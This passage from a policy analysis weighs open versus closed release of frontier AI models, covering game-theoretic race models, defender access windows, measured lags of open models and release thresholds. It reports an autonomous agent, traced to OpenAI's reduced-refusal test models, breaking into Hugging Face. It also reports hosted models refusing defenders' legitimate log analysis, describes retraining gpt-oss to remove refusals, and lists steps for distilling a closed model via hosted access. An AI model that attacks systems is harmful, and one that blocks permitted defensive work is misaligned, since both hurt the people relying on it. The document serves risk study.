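Whether any of these inducements is large enough depends on what a company gains by publishing. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model this decision in a research race. The players are companies or countries of unequal strength. In one version, each player either opens its model fully or keeps it closed. In the other, it can also choose any degree of openness in between, such as publishing only the weights.

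Opening a model helps the developer, because outsiders fix bugs and extend the work, and a better reputation attracts recruits. It also helps rivals, who can study the model and build on it. If *d* is where developer *i* would stand without any openness, its final position is

*position of i* = *dᵢ* + *δᵢaᵢ* + the sum of *Δⱼᵢaⱼ* over all rivals *j*

Here *aᵢ* is 1 if developer *i* opens its model and 0 if it doesn't, *δᵢ* is what it gains from its own openness, and *Δⱼᵢ* is what it gains from the openness of rival *j*. Because the game is winner-takes-all, a developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival. It therefore opens its model only if doing so raises its own position at least as much as the best rival's. The best rival may be a different company after the model is opened.

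A hypothetical example shows why this favours openness among developers who are behind. Suppose three developers stand at 100, 95 and 60, and each would gain 3 by publishing its model. Either of the first two models would be worth 5 to each rival, but the third would be worth only 1. If the leader publishes, its lead over the second shrinks from 5 to 3. If the second publishes, it falls from 5 behind the leader to 7 behind. If the third publishes, its gap to the leader narrows from 40 to 38, so only the third wants to publish. Mladenovic and colleagues reach the same conclusion when everyone starts closed, because a weak player's model gives the leaders little they don't already have.

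They also ask when the race reaches a stable outcome. If partial openness is possible, there is always a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player chooses at random. If players can choose only open or closed, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium other than everyone staying closed is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This matters little for an agreement among a few companies, because four developers have only 16 combinations of open and closed, and a computer can check them all immediately.

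Another result from Mladenovic and colleagues looks doubtful. They measure social welfare by the total progress of all players, and give conditions under which an equilibrium maximises it. One condition requires a developer to stay closed when opening its model would help its rival more than itself. But if opening the model gives the developer 1 unit of progress and its only rival 2, total progress rises by 3. Under their formula, as long as openness helps everybody, total progress is highest when everybody publishes. The race gives developers a competitive reason to stay closed, but that reason is unrelated to the public interest, at least if the public wants only progress.

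*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about leaders using a different economic model. In it, a firm has more reason to stay closed the further it is ahead of the open alternatives, and when the gap widens it may even want to make the open-source community less efficient. Both economic models therefore predict that leading developers will often keep their best AI models closed without any agreement, so a pledge to do so would add little.

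The close followers are the developers whose pledges would lengthen the lag, but the race model can't show how close they are. A company may be far enough behind to gain by publishing its weights, yet close enough that doing so would remove most of the access premium. One possible example is Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

The model also assumes that one player's openness doesn't change what another player gains from being open. If the leaders stopped publishing their models, outside programmers might concentrate on whichever strong model remained open, which would make its developer even less willing to withhold the next one. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the players in the race choose openness while they are developing their models, whereas an access bargain would have to govern the release of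 finished ones. Mladenovic and colleagues leave out money and law, and suggest public commitments as a subject for later work.

Even so, the model gives a rough idea of what it would take to persuade a developer not to publish. The third developer in the invented race gains 2 by publishing, so it would need something worth more than 2 to stay closed, whether in cash, chips or a share of the proceeds from the access bargain. Alternatively, its government could forbid the release, a power that China's draft controls might provide.

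## Models of whom withholding delays

The usual argument for a government paying a developer to withhold a model, or forbidding its release, is that attackers have to wait while defenders prepare. In a July 2026 preprint, Commey points out that this works only if attackers wait longer than defenders. A state agency or a criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train a model on the withheld model's outputs, or use a comparable foreign release. A defender such as a small water utility probably can't do any of these.

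### Four policies

Commey's model begins with a laboratory that has finished a dual-use model, meaning one that helps with both attack and defence. The laboratory chooses one of four policies:

- *Controlled access.* It keeps the weights and offers hosted or approved use.
- *A defender window.* Selected defenders get the model first, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a fixed time.
- *Safeguarded open weights.* It publishes at once, with default safety features that a skilled user can remove.
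- *Minimally restricted open weights.* It publishes at once with few such features.

Attackers are either sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model, or opportunists, who mostly act only when a capable model is easy to get. A social planner adds up the general benefits of each policy and subtracts the harm from attacks. For policies that publish the weights, the planner also subtracts a one-time loss, since nobody can recall the weights.

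### The access advantage

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group's yearly rate of finding one, *λ*, is constant, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

A group that gets its substitute at time *T* keeps it from then on. With a discount rate of *ρ*, that access is worth *e*^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* today. Averaging over all possible times gives the group's discounted access:

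*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

The adversaries' advantage under restriction is their figure minus the defenders':

*A*ₛ − *A*ᴅ = (1/*ρ*) × [*λ*ₛ/(*λ*ₛ + *ρ*) − *λ*ᴅ/(*λ*ᴅ + *ρ*)]

Here S stands for sophisticated adversaries and D for defenders. Since *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) rises with *λ*, the advantage is positive exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90, a difference of about two months.

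Another company's open release would speed up both groups. If such releases added 1 to each rate, the advantage would fall from 0.18 discounted years to about 0.05. Restriction therefore favours adversaries most when their extra speed comes from theft or other routes defenders cannot use, and least when both groups depend on the same open releases.

Even defenders with an account may not get effective access. When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the response team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models, which it was testing internally with reduced refusals. Commey treats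 this as one illustration, since Hugging Face didn't name the providers and nobody has measured how often such refusals occur.

### Who gains most from a release

A planner may care less about discounted years than about who gains new capability by a certain date. If the model has usefulness *q* to a group, releasing it now adds *q* × *e*^(−*λH*) to that group's expected capability after *H* years, where *e*^(−*λH*) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. The table applies this formula to a one-year horizon, using two of Commey's counterexamples and the illustrative rates.

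| Substitution rates (adversary, defender) | Usefulness (adversary, defender) | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 2, 0.5 | 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.95, 0.70 | 1.10, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In the second row, release adds slightly more to the adversaries even though they find substitutes four times as fast, because the model is five times as useful to them. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a substitute, so they gain nearly the full capability in every case. A release can narrow the gap between a hospital and a foreign intelligence agency while also equipping many amateurs.

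### The rate at which release overtakes control

Control is less useful when adversaries find substitutes faster, because it then prevents less of the harm they do. In a simplified version of the model where harm is proportional to capability, Commey derives the substitution rate above which release is better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that control would beat release by 60 units if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Suppose also that these adversaries would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the first day. The ratio of the two, *θ*, is 0.6, and the threshold is

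*λ*\* = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*)

With *ρ* at 0.35, this comes to 0.525 a year, so release is better if adversaries need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If control's initial lead were 90 units, the threshold would be about four months.

If control's lead over release were 120 units, no threshold would exist. Even adversaries who found a substitute immediately could remove only 100 units of that lead, and control would stay 20 ahead because it would still prevent opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. There is also no threshold if release is better even when adversaries have no substitute, perhaps because its benefits to ordinary users are very large.

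In the extreme case, a state already has an adequate model of its own, so withholding a domestic model does not hinder it and may deprive defenders of a tool. Commey finds that safeguarded release is better in that case if its yearly gain, after subtracting opportunistic misuse, exceeds the discount rate times the additional one-time loss. For a loss of 10 units and a discount rate of 0.35, the gain must exceed 3.5 units a year.

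### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a head start is an old idea in software security. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed how long a coordinating body should keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies similar thinking to AI with "differential access", which means shaping access to models with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit most.

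In Commey's model, a defender window succeeds only if the selected defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*ₛ) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*ₛ)*τ*))

With a deployment rate of 0.5 a year, an adversary rate of 4 a year and a window of one year, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the window succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. An unlimited window would raise the chance only to 11.1 per cent. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to about 20 per cent, so a government in this position should spend its money on helping defenders install fixes.

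With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year window would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Both results leave out defenders who were not selected, leaks during the window, slow installation and fixes that don't work.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents attacked and repaired software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one reviewed round, the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials of a patch.

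### What the computed results can support

Commey also compares all four policies in a fuller model, where a large gap in capability does disproportionate harm. At the illustrative starting values, a window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, and controlled access ranks third.

That ranking depends on the inputs, so Commey varied eleven of them together and recorded the best policy for each of 2,048 evenly spread combinations. In a revised version of the preprint, Commey varied more inputs, including the size of each policy's benefits.

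| Best policy | July version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| Defender window | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 15.9% | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 8.2% | 6.8% |

These shares count points inside ranges that Commey chose. They are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely the different points are. In the July version, controlled access came out best at 6.25 per cent of the points when Commey narrowed the ranges and 30.4 per cent when he widened them. The share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.6 to 16.6 per cent. Another analyst who chose different ranges could therefore get quite different shares from the same equations.

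The shares are more informative when broken down by input. Controlled access won 0.8 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.4 per cent in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 25.7 per cent with the slowest adversary substitution to 11.4 per cent with the fastest. Within these ranges, the amount of casual misuse affected the case for control more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did, although the preprint is named after that speed. Commey lists both among the quantities not yet measured.

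### A game of release timing

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model the contest between attacker and defender in more detail in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The laboratory first commits to releasing the model publicly, giving defenders early access, or withholding it from both sides. The attacker and defender then race over each software flaw in one-week rounds. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes another nine weeks to reach every user.

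Nobody has measured how often a given AI model completes each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate the rates from benchmark results. The average times below follow from the panel's estimates for a single flaw.

| Models in use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
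|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both use Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Attacker uses Opus 4.6, defender uses Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |

Giving both sides the newest model speeds them both up, but it helps the attacker more. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps. That can't be the whole explanation, since the defender is slightly faster than the attacker with GPT-4o. The panel also judged that the newer models had improved a great deal at writing exploits. A window lets the defender ship first by keeping the attacker on the older model.

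With two flaws to defend, the laboratory's best choice for Mythos Preview is a window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates for one flaw, a window was best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the pair of models. The best length is much less certain. It depends on the assumed cost of delay, which they had no public data to estimate, and the typical window for Mythos Preview with one flaw was only 12 rounds.

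In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker can get the new model only when the laboratory releases it. Commey drops that assumption. At his illustrative adversary rate of 0.95, the chance that adversaries still have no substitute after 168 days is about 65 per cent. At a rate of 4, it is about 16 per cent, and most of the protection in the game would probably be gone before the 168 days were over.

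One actual period of restricted access has at least led to more defensive work. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms barred Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws within six months, relative to Chinese firms. Vendors fixed the reported flaws as quickly as before, even though there were more of them.

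### The value of an agreement

Neither Commey nor Landolt and colleagues count the value that withholding might have in a negotiation, and the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues does not include it either. Yet Wasil and colleagues found that past security agreements often gave states benefits for joining or staying in.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that release beats control by 10 units on Commey's terms, and that an international agreement would be worth 100. If withholding raises the chance of agreement from 10 to 30 per cent, it adds 20 units of expected value, and the planner should withhold. If it raises the chance only to 15 per cent, it adds 5, and the planner should publish. Someone who used either security model alone would publish in both cases, and in the first would give up a higher chance of agreement, worth 20 units, for a release worth 10.

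The ways adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model affect the access premium differently. If a criminal group steals the model, the security case for withholding it weakens, but a health ministry that wants a lawful, supported service is no better off. A foreign open release also weakens the security case, and it gives the ministry an alternative to signing. Commey combines theft, distillation and foreign releases into one adversary rate, which is convenient for a security model, but a planner assessing an access bargain would have to separate them.

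## Measured distance between open and closed models

A foreign open model gives a health ministry a good alternative to signing an access bargain only if it performs nearly as well as the model on offer. Researchers usually measure the distance as a lag in months. They take the open model's score on a test, find the date when a closed model first scored as high, and count the time since then.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this method to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, scored 51. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind and also 9 points behind. The access premium depends on the points, because a state deciding whether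 to sign compares the models it could use now. The lag is more useful for guessing how long today's offer will stay ahead.

The lag also grows between releases. An open model that trails by three months when it is released will trail by seven if no better open model appears for four months. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average over all days.

### Epoch AI's estimate

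Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on average. It uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The extra month could easily be due to chance, because a five-month window contains only a handful of leading open releases.

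The measured lag depends heavily on the words "significantly better". Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. But both scores are uncertain, with ranges of roughly 148 to 159 and 151 to 161 respectively. To allow for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

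Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Someone who read only "four months" might therefore underestimate what a state would gain from the closed model. In the earlier invented example, where each point was worth one unit a year, a lasting gap of 8 points would make the offer worth 160 units rather than 100.

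The true gap may be larger than the index suggests. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading laboratories keep some of their strongest models unreleased. A provider could offer one of those models in an access bargain.

### What an average hides

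Two models can have similar index scores even if one is much worse at the task a state cares about. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Some of CAISI's published results are below, next to those for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
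| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 32% | 71% |

On this evidence, a school system that wants help with mathematics would gain almost nothing from the closed model, while a ministry that has to move old software to a new language might gain a lot. The mathematics test may understate the difference between the models, because both score 96 per cent and a better model could score only slightly higher.

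To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. The method gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and finds the values that best fit all the results. The chance of success is *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's reporting scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

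By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them afterwards to make the Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how the model performs on unfamiliar tasks, since two of CAISI's tests used tasks that developers couldn't have trained on.

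A single model's lag can also differ by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but that on cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Cyber tests

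Governments have tested open models most closely on cyber attacks. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

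The evaluation used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically trained novice to those requiring ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

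DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the headline less well. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so on that test it lagged the frontier by more than seven months. However, a run cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

UK AISI puts less weight on the network tests because it had fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway may lack the security knowledge for the next step or lose track of a long plan. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the measured lag is probably slightly too long. The open models had matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen.

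Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was an early sign of how open models would do after those jumps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British and American institutes published in July, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The institutes' overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from that one benchmark, and they did not state the lag in months.

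By October, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it trailed closed models by six to seven months. That could mean the jumps in April had widened the gap again, although Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests. An earlier study of 291 tasks by the safety firm Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

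### Who sets the lag

Chinese companies published all the open models tested above. The leading open model overall in late 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, 177 days behind.

If Amazon had promised restraint and withheld Ergo, the lag would still have been 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been openly available. If Moonshot AI had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, the lag would have been longer, though perhaps less than 177 days, since Z.ai or DeepSeek might have released a model before then.

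OpenAI's own open release in 2025 had just as little effect. The company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b that August, and the model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Eleven days earlier, the Chinese company Alibaba had published a version of Qwen3-235B that scores 145.8. On those estimates, the lag would have been no longer if OpenAI had not released gpt-oss-120b.

The models at the top of the index are already closed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind. A pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to keep such models closed would therefore change the present lag very little. It would still have some value as insurance, because if one of them published its best model, the lag would immediately fall from about three months to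 zero.

An open model can also fall in the rankings quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored 47 on a revised version of that index, compared with 65 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A gap of 18 points seems inconsistent with a lag of 93 days, but both figures can be right if the closed models have just made a large jump, or if the underlying tests differ.

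Many states could not easily run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which is small enough for a good personal computer, scored 20 on the same index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. For a government without a data centre, the free alternative may therefore lag by closer to a year than three months, unless it rents computing power or pays another company to run the larger model.

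### Why followers stay close

*China’s AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours article, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet puts China's best models only about six and a half months behind. One reason is that repeating a result takes much less computing than reaching it first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with less than a sixth of that computing. Such savings may now come even sooner. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, then less than six months old, with perhaps an eleventh of the computing, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

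Published research accounts for some of the saving. The first company to make a new training method work also pays for the failed experiments, which followers can skip by reading its report. DeepSeek, for example, published a technical report on V4 that anyone can use, including Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Chinese companies have also made their own advances, particularly in getting more out of fewer chips.

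The followers still need chips, and 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American chips. Chinese companies have rented many of these in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on these rentals, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result.

Followers can also learn from the leading models directly, through distillation:

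1. The follower prepares a large set of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, through the provider's API or through somebody who resells access, and saves the answers. Answers that include the model's reasoning are worth more.
3. It throws out the bad answers. This is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.
4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that remain.

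The follower never sees the weights, so a developer can keep its model closed and still lose some of its lead this way.

### The accusations of distillation

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities" against advanced American models, The Korea Times reports. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

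Both sides could be partly right, because a company may have collected millions of answers from an American model and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. The best evidence of collection would be the providers' records of who sent which requests. To find out how much the answers helped, someone would have to train the same model without them and compare the two, which only the Chinese companies could do.

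Test results are weaker evidence of distillation because they have other explanations. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor results on software attacks. That would make sense if American models had refused to answer the most dangerous questions, leaving little to copy. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than it was overall, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Z.ai also relied on distillation. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, but a company that tuned its model to the public tests would get the same result without copying anybody.

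The providers' attempts to stop distillation may offer a better test. In October Anthropic described stronger defences, and providers have begun to obscure their models' reasoning, which reportedly troubles DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months. A longer lag would suggest that distillation had mattered, but the tighter rules on renting chips could also lengthen it. Raschka's December figure of 93 days shows no such growth, but models take months to train, so a few weeks is too short a time to judge.

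### Whether hosted access would feed imitators

If distillation does matter, an access bargain could undermine itself. It would give hosted access to many more ministries, hospitals and universities, and an imitator would need only one of them to pass on the model's answers. The imitator could then train its own model on them and release it openly, including to the states that had signed.

In the invented example, the offer was worth 100 units with a lag of four months, and each month of lag was worth 25. If wider access let imitators catch up a month sooner, the offer would fall to 75 units for every state, even though the provider had published nothing and kept all its promises. If the provider could prevent this with controls that made its service 10 per cent less useful, the offer would be worth 90, so the state should prefer the service with controls.

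Real controls may have greater drawbacks than that. A provider can limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious patterns and hide the model's reasoning. But a health ministry may have good reason to send millions of similar requests, a defence ministry won't want a foreign company reading its requests, and officials who have to justify a decision may need to see the reasoning. The provider could avoid the leak completely by giving nobody outside the company access, but that would leave it with nothing to offer.

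Withholding a model's weights still slows imitators, even if they can distill the model through hosted access. Anyone with the weights can collect as many answers as their computers can produce, unmonitored, or can skip distillation and adapt the model directly. An imitator using hosted access has to avoid detection, pay for each answer and then train its own model, which takes time. Withholding the weights can therefore keep open models behind closed ones, but only for as long as imitators need to catch up.

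That time depends more on chips and the providers' defences than on what American developers promise about their weights. If the lag grew from four months to nine, the offer in the example would rise from 100 units to 225.

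## Experiments that could set a release threshold

Before developers can agree to hold back their strongest models, they have to decide which models the agreement would cover. Lawmakers often use a model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to check but only loosely related to what the model can do. Experiments can test for dangerous abilities directly. They can also show whether safeguards built into the weights work well enough for developers to safely publish any model without a threshold.

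### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Because users can retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before publishing it. Developers had previously judged an open model's safety mainly by how often it refused such requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch.

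According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to answer two questions:

1. Could an attacker raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyber attacks? In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

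For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, search the web and answer specialist questions. For cyber attacks, they trained it on 264 security challenges. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, they also compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. The retrained model never beat o3 on the cyber tests, and both failed every simulated network attack unless they received hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High. Wallace and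 colleagues thought the release might add a little, but not much, to the biological capabilities already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

The testers didn't retrain the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. The answer to the first question could instead understate what gpt-oss can do, since a real attacker might have better data or tools than the testers used.

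### A baseline that moves

OpenAI's second question concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Measuring this is sensible because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already freely available.

Marginal risk becomes a problem when developers use it as a threshold. Suppose a developer considers a release safe if the model scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on some test of danger. Five releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best open model's score by 15 points. A developer whose model fails in June could also release it in July because a less careful competitor had released a similar model in between.

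Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's standard "a moving target" and object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

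By late 2026 the baseline was much higher. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of the 13. The median expert scored below 31 per cent. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means that the model doesn't materially worsen the threat compared with similar open models. That rating is consistent with the test, because four other models scored within about a point of Beam, but it doesn't mean that Beam knows little about pathogens.

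Reflection also ran a small trial of whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. Even if Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, both models might still help a great deal.

The alternative is an absolute threshold, which doesn't change when someone else releases a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argues that this threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones. The provider of a closed model can assess it as people will actually use it, but the developer of an open model has to consider the greatest capability a skilled team could draw out of it.

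Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower, and they note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open models. They recommend weighing a model's capabilities, likely users and setting of use against society's ability to withstand harm. By that reasoning, a model could be safe enough for a country with good cyber defences but too dangerous for one without them. An open release reaches both countries on the same day, so a cautious threshold would have to suit the less prepared one.

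A fixed threshold may also come too late, because the best openly released models may already have passed the level that OpenAI checked for before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro has since roughly matched GPT-5 overall in CAISI's tests. That doesn't show that it matches GPT-5 in biology, though, and developers sometimes apply the High label as a precaution.

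### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests can't show whether a model helps someone do physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Staff gave them objectives and a fully equipped laboratory, but didn't tell them how to do the tasks.

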